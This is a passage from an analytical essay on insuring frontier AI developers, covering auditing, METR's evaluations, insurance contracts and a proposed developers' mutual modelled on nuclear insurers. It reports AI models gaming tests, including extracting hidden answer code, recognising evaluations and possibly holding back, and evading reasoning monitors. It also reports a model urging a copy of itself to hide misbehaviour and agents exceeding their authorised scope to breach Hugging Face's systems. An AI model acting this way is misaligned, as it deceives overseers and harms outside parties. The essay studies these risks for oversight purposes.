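The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level. It refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. They add that a level 1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Two developers could therefore publish equally favourable reports in 2028 after very different amounts of scrutiny. An underwriter would have to read each report's methods section, which the Act requires, before giving either developer credit for passing.

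### What a clean report is worth

Trout and colleagues advise underwriters to ask which standards a customer has been audited against and to use the audit report to speed up their own work. This is reasonable for facts an auditor has checked, such as who can approve a release or whether the company reviews its incidents, because an underwriter who trusts the auditor doesn't need to check them again.

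But the Illinois audit focuses on losses that would fall mostly on the developer rather than its insurers. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly can't get more than about $300 million of cover, so its insurers would pay less than a third of a $1 billion loss. They would be more exposed to copyright suits and claims that a chatbot encouraged someone's suicide, neither of which fits the definition.

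The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would be more useful because they also cover ordinary errors, data theft, and social harms such as addiction and self-harm. Copyright isn't on their list, so an insurer insuring against copyright claims would still need its own review of the training data.

The audit may also cover less of the company than the policy does. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the best-behaved product and readers apply the result to the whole company. A developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and an experimental model that its own engineers use with far fewer restrictions. If the experimental model deletes a supplier's data, the insurer may have to pay, even if the audit of the chatbot was accurate.

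Reports also go out of date when a developer changes a model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version and safety settings, and withdrawing the finding automatically when those conditions change. An insurer could write the same conditions into its policy, so that a change that cancels the finding also triggers a review of the premium.

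Even with these limits, a good audit can be worth a lot of money. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is careless. It expects a careless developer to cost it 5% of the policy limit each year and a careful one 1%. On $300 million of cover, the expected loss is $5.4 million a year. Suppose also that the auditor criticises 70% of careless developers and, by mistake, 10% of careful ones. After a clean report, the chance that the developer is careless falls to about 8%, and the expected loss falls to $3.9 million. The saving of $1.5 million would pay for a level 2 audit priced at the bottom of the estimated range.

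If the auditor criticised only 20% of careless developers, a clean report would lower the expected loss by just $0.2 million. The report's value depends almost entirely on how good the auditor is, which an insurer without technical staff would struggle to judge. The insurer also had to supply the 5% and the 1% itself, because an audit that checks only whether a developer followed its procedures cannot provide them. Relying on someone else's experts therefore does little to fix the lack of method.

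### Who pays the auditor, and who could sue

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. The Illinois Act bars fees that depend on the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Evaluators who work with developers voluntarily have a similar incentive because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, they may lose access to future models if they publish something embarrassing.

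An auditor can also depend too heavily on one client without owning any of its shares. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it pays 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. If an auditor worked only for five frontier developers and charged them equally, each would pay 20%. With so few developers, a specialist would need other kinds of work to meet the usual limits. The Illinois Act sets no such limit.

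Individual auditors may have personal ties to the companies they audit. Many experts on frontier AI hold shares in their former employers, which may be hard to sell while the company is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. The Illinois ban on financial interests refers to the auditing organisation. For individual staff, the Act requires only that the report disclose any conflicts, so an underwriter should check those disclosures early.

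If an insurer pays a large claim because an audit was wrong, it probably won't recover much by suing the auditor. The auditor's contract is with the developer, so the insurer may have no right to sue unless the auditor agreed to let the insurer rely on the report. Most auditors also have little money compared with the possible losses. An auditor that was paid $1 million for an audit could hardly repay a $300 million claim.

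Making auditors fully liable could also backfire. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would turn down the riskiest systems, where an independent check is most valuable, because the fee wouldn't justify the risk of a ruinous lawsuit. Auditors might also fear that a developer would sue them if its share price fell after a critical report. The legal protection that Brundage and colleagues propose for good-faith audits would give insurers more auditors to choose from but less chance of recovering money from a bad one.

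### Whether there are enough auditors

Brundage and colleagues think that only a few hundred people, across all the specialist non-profits and government institutes, work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. The estimate of more than 500 AI assurance firms in the UK is a misleading guide to how much help is available, because a firm may be good at checking recruitment software for bias without knowing how to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack.

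An insurer can't easily use credentials to tell auditors apart. Trout et al. and Brundage et al. both call for new programmes to accredit auditors, which suggests that frontier AI has no established programme yet.

The shortage also affects what governments can require. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers must undergo these evaluations only if they can find qualified assessors.

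For a yearly audit of the leading developers, though, the shortage may be manageable. If six developers each needed ten specialists for six months, the audits would take 30 person-years annually, or a tenth of the time of 300 specialists. Those specialists already have other jobs, and some would have to step aside because of conflicts of interest, but there may still be enough of them. Brundage and colleagues also think auditors could cover most frontier developers at the lower levels, especially if they trained academic researchers to help. There wouldn't be enough people to supervise every developer at the highest levels, or to examine thousands of deployers.

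### Whether insurers would keep auditors honest

Since developers have reasons to prefer a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways of paying auditors, including payment by insurers. An insurer loses money if an audit misses a serious problem, so it should want an accurate report. It could refuse reports from auditors it considered careless, who would then lose business. CSIS also expects independent checks to help insurers, and recommends that governments license the organisations that do them.

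This is a good argument for auditing deployers, whose failures are fairly frequent and rarely exceed the policy limit. It is weaker for auditing frontier developers. An insurer that has sold $300 million of cover pays the same amount whether the damage is $300 million or $30 billion. It has reason to pay an auditor to find out how likely a $300 million loss is, but gains nothing from learning how much worse the loss could get, which matters most to everyone else. Brundage and colleagues themselves think insurance is more likely to reduce the everyday risks of using AI than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

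The premiums may also be too small to pay for the deepest audits. An insurer that covered a developer for $300 million and spent 5% of the premiums Trout expects on assessment would have $0.9 million to $1.5 million a year, enough for a level 1 audit and perhaps a level 2. A level 3 audit would cost several million dollars a year, and Brundage and colleagues say that at that level the money must come from someone other than the developer. Insurers could pay part of it, but governments or an industry-wide levy would probably have to provide the rest.

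By Schwarcz and Wolff's reasoning, competition among insurers could also weaken the discipline, because a developer's broker can go to an insurer that accepts a lenient auditor. A shared list of acceptable auditors would help if the main insurers kept to it.

Insurers would also be very slow to find out which auditors were careless. If six developers each had a 1% chance of a major loss every year, insurers would expect one loss about every 17 years. If bad auditing let each developer's risk double to 2%, there would still be about a 30% chance of no losses in ten years, and the auditors would appear to be doing well.

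Repeating part of an audit would give an answer sooner. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. If insurers paid a second auditor to repeat a tenth of a $1 million audit at each of six developers, they would spend $600,000 a year in total. However, they would need the developers' permission, because the Illinois Act guarantees access only for the auditor the developer hired.

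## GPT-5.6 Sol and the July 2026 incidents: what expert assessors could not establish

An insurer or auditor with qualified staff and the developer's permission can still fail to learn what it needs to know. In June 2026 METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with more access than most outsiders get, but it couldn't produce a measurement of the model's ability that it trusted, so an insurer that had hired METR's whole staff wouldn't have had one either. The next month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

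### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them it paid experienced professionals to do the work and timed them. The model then attempts each task six times. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. A simple version of the curve is:

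Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

An insurer would care more about 99% reliability than 50%. On the same curve, the model is 99% reliable only at tasks that take a person about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

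The 50% figure can also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An underwriter who assumed a 50% chance of success on every task would underestimate the failure rate for a customer whose agent does only a task it always fails.

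### Three results for one model

On 26 June METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied it with the finished model, a "railfree" version, and the raw text of the model's reasoning. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

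The model's time horizon depends on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap that frontier models would take more than 18 months to cover if their horizons doubled every four months. Part of the problem is that the test has too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. Estimates for other models are uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

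How to score cheating depends on what the assessor wants to know. Counting it as failure may understate what the model could do for a criminal who doesn't care about rules. For a business's insurer, cheating could itself lead to claims, because an agent that tampers with a program's tests instead of fixing the program leaves the business with a faulty product that looks finished. That insurer would learn more from the rate of cheating than from the time horizon, but METR warns that the rate can change with the wording of the instructions, and a customer's instructions will differ from METR's.

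METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It sensibly relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, but those scores came from OpenAI, the company under assessment. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

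### Longer tests and deeper access

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially at work that software can check, but they did worse at judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but they don't resolve how to score a model that cheats.

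Spending more time inside a developer helps assessors in some ways. In September, METR (2026) reported on Claude Opus 5.5 after testing it on five tasks over ten business days, and did not assess the model's alignment. For a study published in November, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that their best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

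That range is wide for 11 weeks of work, and limited access explains only part of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. An insurer therefore can't resolve this uncertainty by hiring the developer's researchers.

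An insurer that must rely on the published report knows even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this access remains at the company's discretion.

### When a model recognises a test

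Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters to an insurer because the model may behave better in the test than in actual use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI later found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to system card passages that the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading software that monitors a model's reasoning.

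Suppose an agent recognises 80% of its tests and breaks its operator's rules in only 0.1% of those, but in 2% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise. The tester would observe a rate of about 0.48%, less than a quarter of the rate in real tasks. With 10,000 tests, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.35% to 0.62%, and more tests would narrow it around 0.48% without bringing it closer to 2%.

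A model's awareness that it is being tested can also affect its scores on tests of ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Zvi suspects that the model detected the test and held back. This is only a guess, since the two sets of tests may measure different things and another outside evaluator had mixed results, but an underwriter can't rule it out.

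Good results become harder to interpret too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the testing company Gray Swan's tests 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model Gray Swan tested. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. OpenAI may have made its newer model more honest, or the model may have become better at cheating unnoticed. METR had warned in June that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot settle this, because an assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

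The problem is less serious for an insurer covering a refund agent, because the insurer can check records of real refunds the agent handled when nothing suggested it was being tested. A developer's insurer has no comparable record of how an unreleased model behaves in ordinary use.

### How an assessment ages

Even an accurate assessment describes the models that existed when the assessor did the work. During a policy, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(policy length ÷ doubling time). METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024, although it calculated these figures before correcting a mistake in its measurements in March. Trout and colleagues use a doubling time of four months.

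| Length of policy | Growth if horizons double every 196 days | Every four months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| Six months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| Twelve months | 3.6 times | 8 times | 17 times |

These figures compare successive frontier models, so the assessment becomes outdated at this rate if the customer always switches to the newest model or is a developer that keeps building new ones. A model that the customer never replaces doesn't become eight times as capable during the year.

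A cyber insurer's assessment can become outdated even when the customer changes nothing, because attackers get better models. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168. The institute tested Astra without the public version's guardrails. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

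### Task length is not expected loss

An eightfold rise in task length doesn't imply an eightfold rise in claims. Suppose a retailer's agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year and wrongly pays 0.05% of them, at $200 each. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. If a newer model wrongly pays only 0.02%, the expected loss falls to $4,000, even if its time horizon is eight times as long.

But the retailer may use the better model for more dangerous work. If it also lets the agent carry out 50 database migrations a year, each with a 1% chance of a $500,000 failure, the expected annual loss rises by $250,000. The time horizon is the same in both cases, but the loss changes with the work the retailer gives the agent and how closely people supervise it. Trout and colleagues also report that agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their capability, so businesses may hand over longer tasks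 before the agents can do them dependably.

Results from real work can also differ a lot from METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Months earlier, METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks 50% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the gap is large. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them.

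In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that the length of real tasks AI can do is growing much more slowly than METR's trend suggests. If he is right, insurers have more time than the table implies. They still can't assume that losses will grow slowly, since an agent that often fails at real work can cause many losses.

### What an underwriter could have known before July

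From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation exceeded their authorised scope and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that developers share. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

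An underwriter deciding on 1 July whether to insure OpenAI could have read METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Besides the cheating, the report mentioned incidents at OpenAI in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Both were good reasons to worry that an agent might ignore its limits. But nobody could have calculated from them how likely a breach was that month, who the victim would be or how much it would cost.

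METR found some reassurance in the same evidence, because OpenAI had noticed the misbehaviour and reported it, which suggested that it would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR was discussing whether OpenAI could recognise a model's bad tendencies, not how quickly it could trace an attack, so the slow discovery in July doesn't disprove this. An insurer needs to know about both, since losses can keep growing until somebody stops the agents.

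A good underwriter could have asked whether agents being tested could reach outside networks, who watched them, and how quickly staff could shut them down. With permission, an inspector could then have tested the barriers, much as Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors looked inside boilers. That might have revealed a weakness, although OpenAI's own experts had not prevented the breach. Better staff and access could have helped the underwriter judge OpenAI's precautions, but would not have produced a reliable probability of a breach.

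An honest answer from a developer may also be too optimistic. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk only after incidents during cybersecurity tests. The insurer also cannot simply use July's breach to predict the next one, because developers usually change their precautions after a serious failure. OpenAI says its safety and alignment work began growing significantly faster after the breach.

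### What insurers can do in the contract

Insurers can argue that they don't need to predict a year of AI development, because they can sell shorter policies, require notice of model changes, cap payouts and charge extra for uncertainty. All of these measures help, but each leaves someone worse off.

A three-month policy lets the insurer change its price or leave before the system has changed much, but the insurer has to pay for more assessments. If each costs $20,000 and the customer pays $100,000 a year in premiums, moving from annual to quarterly assessment raises the cost from 20% of the premium to 80%. Assessments also take time, and METR's time-horizon evaluation alone takes at least one to two weeks. The customer, meanwhile, risks losing its cover after one bad quarter. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so a customer sued six months after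 a failure might no longer be covered unless it had bought an extension.

If customers have to report model changes, the insurer gets information when it needs it, without the cost of fixed quarterly reviews. The insurer and the customer have to agree on which changes count. If a customer makes 12 important changes a year and each takes a specialist ten hours to review, the insurer needs 120 hours a year for that customer. A team of ten specialists with 4,000 customers would have four and a half hours a year for each. A clause that applied only to product releases would also have missed the July breach, which happened during testing. A developer's insurer would need notice of important internal tests, but the developer might not want to reveal an unreleased model to get insurance.

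A cap on payouts is the least expensive way for an insurer to protect itself. Suppose a customer has a 2% chance each year of a $1 million loss and a 0.2% chance of a $50 million loss. The expected loss is $120,000 a year, but with a $1 million cap the insurer expects to pay $22,000. If the chance of the larger loss is really 1%, the insurer's expected cost rises by $8,000, while the customer's expected uninsured loss rises from $98,000 to $490,000.

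A contract that caps payment per incident also has to define an incident. Fortune reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the July attack. Under a contract that pays up to $1 million per incident, the insurer would owe at most $1 million if the attack counts as one incident, but up to $700 million if it counts as 700. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify when several losses count as one.

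Charging for uncertainty works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 customers for $1 million each. In a normal year, 1% of them make a full claim, which costs the insurer $10 million. The insurer thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a fault in a shared model will lead 30% of them to make full claims, which would cost $300 million. Its expected claims are $24.5 million a year, but it needs another $275.5 million in reserve to pay all the claims in a bad year. If investors want an extra 10% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must collect about $27.6 million more, which more than doubles the price of the cover.

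Customers who know their systems are safe may refuse to pay that much. The insurer could hold less capital by accepting fewer customers who use the same model, but it would then have to turn away some users of the most popular models, for which it would probably have the most claims data.

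## A mutual owned by developers: the nuclear precedent

Frontier developers already buy insurance, but it would pay for only a small part of a major disaster. According to Trout, claims over their models could fall under ordinary professional liability or general liability policies, and occasionally under cyber policies. Few of these policies mention AI, and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so a developer may well be covered for claims over hallucinated answers or copyright. It probably has very little cover for catastrophes, because the policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

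Press reports in October 2025 put the limit on OpenAI's cover at about $300 million. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone was five times that amount. Trout wrote in January 2026 that insurers were "balking" at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against both companies. The October reports also raised the possibility of self-insurance, in which a developer sets aside its own money for claims.

Self-insurance has become more realistic since then. In his 2025 paper, Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. He thought a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most insurers would cover for any company, might bankrupt Anthropic unless it could raise more from investors. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Not all of that revenue would be available to pay claims, but a $300 million policy matters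 much less to a company of that size.

Large companies often self-insure through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google and Microsoft both have one. A captive could get expertise from its parent's engineers, but it has little reason to overrule them. Trout wants a more independent insurer that can still use the same engineers.

### How the mutual would work

A mutual is an insurer owned by the companies it insures. Trout proposes a law requiring each of the few most advanced developers to carry perhaps $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as biological attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer couldn't exclude those risks, and cover from a captive wouldn't count. Few ordinary insurers would want to sell so much cover, which would give developers a reason to form a mutual.

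The members would occasionally lend engineers to the mutual. An OpenAI engineer might, for example, help it judge whether Anthropic had tested a safeguard hard enough. The mutual would base premiums on each member's risk and level of activity, and return any surplus. It could also pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone. Members would have a reason to press one another to be careful because they would all pay for each other's accidents.

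If the developers couldn't agree, governments would make commercial insurers form a joint underwriting association, which pools many insurers' money to cover a difficult risk. Trout expects this to cost developers more, so the threat should encourage them to form a mutual. Trout and colleagues also list a developers' mutual among possible ways to cover the largest AI risks, along with government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

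### What nuclear operators set up

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nuclear operators then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which staff from one plant help inspect another. They also formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to pay for replacement electricity when an accident shut a reactor for a long time.

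INPO tracked how often reactors shut down automatically without warning, analysed the causes and recommended remedies. The industry's goal for 1985 was an average of no more than three such shutdowns per reactor, and by 1990 the average had fallen to about 1.6. These figures come from Taylor (1992), *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, a memo by the top staff official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Taylor also found that the most dangerous near-accidents of the 1970s had no equivalent in the 1980s.

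It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Taylor calls its inspections a significant factor but gives much of the credit to regulation. For example, new rules made one backup cooling system between five and 100 times more reliable. He had an interest in praising his own agency, but he also says the separate contributions of the regulator, INPO and the operators "cannot be measured". He doesn't mention insurers. Trout thinks the safety record is "in no small part thanks to insurers", which is more than this evidence supports.

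The evidence Trout cites for the common claim that NEIL charges less to plants with good INPO ratings is about a different insurer, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). Such a discount at NEIL would be a close precedent for the AI mutual. ANI, however, is a pool of commercial insurers, formed after a 1957 law required operators to carry cover. It employs nuclear engineers to inspect each plant and adds a surcharge for plants they rate poorly. ANI's ratings tend to match INPO's safety index, but possibly only because both groups of inspectors noticed the same problems.

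ANI covered harm to the public, while the mutuals covered operators' own losses. Trout's AI mutual would cover harm to the public, so ANI is the closer nuclear precedent. ANI resembles the joint underwriting association he ranks second. ANI also shows that an insurer can hire engineers and inspect plants without being owned by the companies it insures.

### One accident in 400 reactor-years

Trout also cites nuclear power as evidence that insurers can price a catastrophe with very little data. He says that by the 1970s insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The latest government report had put the rate at one in 20,000, and Trout argues that the insurers' estimate was much closer to the actual rate.

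The figure of one in 400 comes from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that inferred it from premiums. No insurer published the figure. Nuclear Mutual Limited (NML), another insurer owned by operators, charged about $1.38 million a year to cover damage of up to $375 million. Chernick and colleagues assumed that 85% of the premium was for claims, and that 75% of the cost of claims came from losses large enough to reach the limit. That leaves about $880,000 a year for such losses, enough to pay for one $375 million loss every 426 years.

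The same calculation gives different results for other kinds of cover.

| Insurer | What it covered in 1981 | Maximum payment | Implied frequency, in reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI, liability | Harm to the public | $160 million | 1 in 277 to 1 in 353 |
| ANI, property | Damage to the plant | $300 million | 1 in 327 to 1 in 571 |
| NML | Damage to the plant | $375 million | 1 in 426 |
| NEIL | Replacement electricity | $156 million | 1 in 187 |

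These are rough figures that don't include Chernick and colleagues' adjustments for investment income, refunds and extra charges to members. The range for ANI's liability cover is based on its average premium and an assumed cost of $73 million to $93 million for a major accident, which is less than the maximum payment.

The premiums date from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then, ordinary American commercial reactors had run for 517 reactor-years, or 416 without the small early reactors, and had one accident bad enough to end a reactor's working life. An insurer could therefore have reached roughly one in 400 just by counting. The 75% in the calculation also comes largely from the cost of Three Mile Island, so the result is poor evidence that insurers foresaw the accident.

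In 1973, before the Three Mile Island accident, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Herbert Denenberg, made a similar calculation and got one in 1,700 per reactor-year. Chernick and colleagues doubted his method because he used the price of only the last million dollars of cover, which might not reflect the insurers' view of the risk. Still, if his figure was right, the chance of at least one serious accident in 517 reactor-years was about 26%. At the government's figure of one in 20,000, it was less than 3%. Three Mile Island is therefore a good reason to think that the government's figure was too low and that insurers' caution was justified even before the accident.

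However, the government report estimated how often a reactor core would melt, while the insurers were estimating how often large claims would occur. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant shut a reactor for 72 weeks without melting its core. Had NEIL existed, the shutdown would have led to a large claim for replacement electricity. At Three Mile Island the core partly melted, but by 1981 ANI had paid or set aside only about $78 million for liability claims, less than half its limit.

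Trout cites Taylor's memo as proof that the insurers were more accurate, but the memo doesn't compare their estimates with anything. Taylor added up how close reactors had come to core damage each year and found a downward trend. He trusted the trend but warned of "large uncertainties" in the actual frequency. The later accident record doesn't support an annual risk of one in 400 per reactor either. At that rate, 100 reactors would have a serious accident about every four years, yet no American power reactor has melted down since 1979, so either the estimate was too high or reactors became much safer.

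Trout argues more broadly that insurers do reasonably well with catastrophes they have decided to cover and badly with those they haven't thought about. Life insurers, who had planned for pandemics, got through Covid-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers lost heavily because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion. This is a good argument for making an AI insurer study specific disasters in advance, but it doesn't show that the insurer would estimate their probability correctly.

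### Why developers are harder to insure together

NML covered about 36 reactors in 1981, whereas a developers' mutual might have six members. If each had $2 billion of cover and a 1% chance a year of needing all of it, the mutual would expect to pay $120 million a year in claims, or $20 million per member. If premiums were set to match expected claims, one full claim would use up nearly 17 years of premiums from all six members.

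The nuclear mutuals dealt with this by charging members more after a large loss. According to Chernick and colleagues, NEIL could demand five times the annual premium, and NML fourteen times. If the AI mutual demanded fourteen times the premium from the five members that hadn't had the accident, it would raise $1.4 billion. Even with that year's premiums, it would be $480 million short. Higher premiums could cover the difference, but they would not solve the problem of several members having the same failure. A new way of getting past safeguards might work on several developers' models at once. If all six claimed in full, the mutual would owe $12 billion and could ask only the same six companies for more money.

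Outsiders might also learn little about the risk from the mutual's premiums, because an insurer that can demand more money later can charge less now. Chernick and colleagues concluded that the price charged by a nuclear mutual was only tenuously connected to its expected costs.

Reactors were also easier to compare. Chernick and colleagues counted reactors of the standard American design and left out six of other types. Including those six would have raised the accident rate to one in 270, because one of them had also had a serious accident. Deciding which AI models belong together would be much harder. A "model-year" could describe a chatbot answering simple questions or thousands of agents with access to company networks, and the developer might replace either within months.

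Sharing engineers would be harder too. Most American nuclear operators served separate areas, so they lost few customers by letting another operator's staff see how they ran a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from Google could take OpenAI's ideas back. The mutual could require a waiting period before the engineer worked on similar projects, but Google might then be reluctant to lend its best people. Permanent staff would avoid some of this difficulty, though they would need regular contact with developers to stay current.

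Even the best engineers might not be able to give the mutual a reliable probability, because developers' own experts have no dependable way to estimate one. Members could still help the mutual recognise a weak test or an unusually careless practice, which most insurers cannot do now.

### Whether members would be strict with one another

Members may have little financial reason to police one another. Suppose one developer becomes careless and its annual chance of a $2 billion claim rises from 1% to 2%. The mutual's expected cost rises by $20 million a year. If all six members share that equally, each pays about $3.3 million, which a large developer would barely notice. A member might rather pay that than start a dispute with a company that will soon be inspecting the member's own models.

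Members probably have more to fear from public anger. Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry, and Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt every developer. That gives members a strong reason to prevent disasters, but it could also give them a reason to keep a near miss quiet, especially if no one outside the mutual knows about it.

Trout also acknowledges that an insurer covering the whole industry could reduce its claims by keeping normal practice undemanding, because courts in negligence cases often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry. The insurer would want every member to meet the usual standard, but might oppose a higher one. Trout proposes strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The mutual could then save money only by preventing harm or disputing who caused it.

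The mutual could also be too strict with a competitor. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal competition law. Trout notes that the exemption doesn't protect an overt boycott, so the mutual couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily. But a boycott might be hard to tell from a safety decision. If five established developers refused to insure a sixth just before it released a better model, they might be right that its safeguards were poor, but their refusal could also keep the model off the market, because the law would require cover. The Act's exemption also might not apply if members used their meetings to discuss prices or release dates.

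A developer in that position would need a quick way to appeal to someone outside the mutual. Whoever heard the appeal would have to understand the technical evidence, so the mutual would not remove the need for independent experts.

### Outside reinsurers and public oversight

Trout responds to the worry about leniency by saying that no single member would control the mutual's board. He would also require the mutual to have a high financial-strength rating, so that members couldn't keep premiums too low to pay claims. Both rules would help, but neither would stop six members from agreeing to be lenient with one another's models. A rating agency can check the mutual's capital more easily than it can check whether a safeguard works.

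Outside reinsurers could put more pressure on the mutual. Chernick and colleagues report that ANI's commercial members reinsured about half of their exposure abroad. If reinsurers agreed to pay $1 billion of each $2 billion claim, they would lose money when the mutual was too lenient, and they could demand to see its inspection reports. They could also still pay claims when all the members were in trouble at once. But reinsurers would need their own experts to judge the reports, and developers might object to sending the reports abroad. Without such experts, a reinsurer would have to trust the mutual or charge heavily for the uncertainty.

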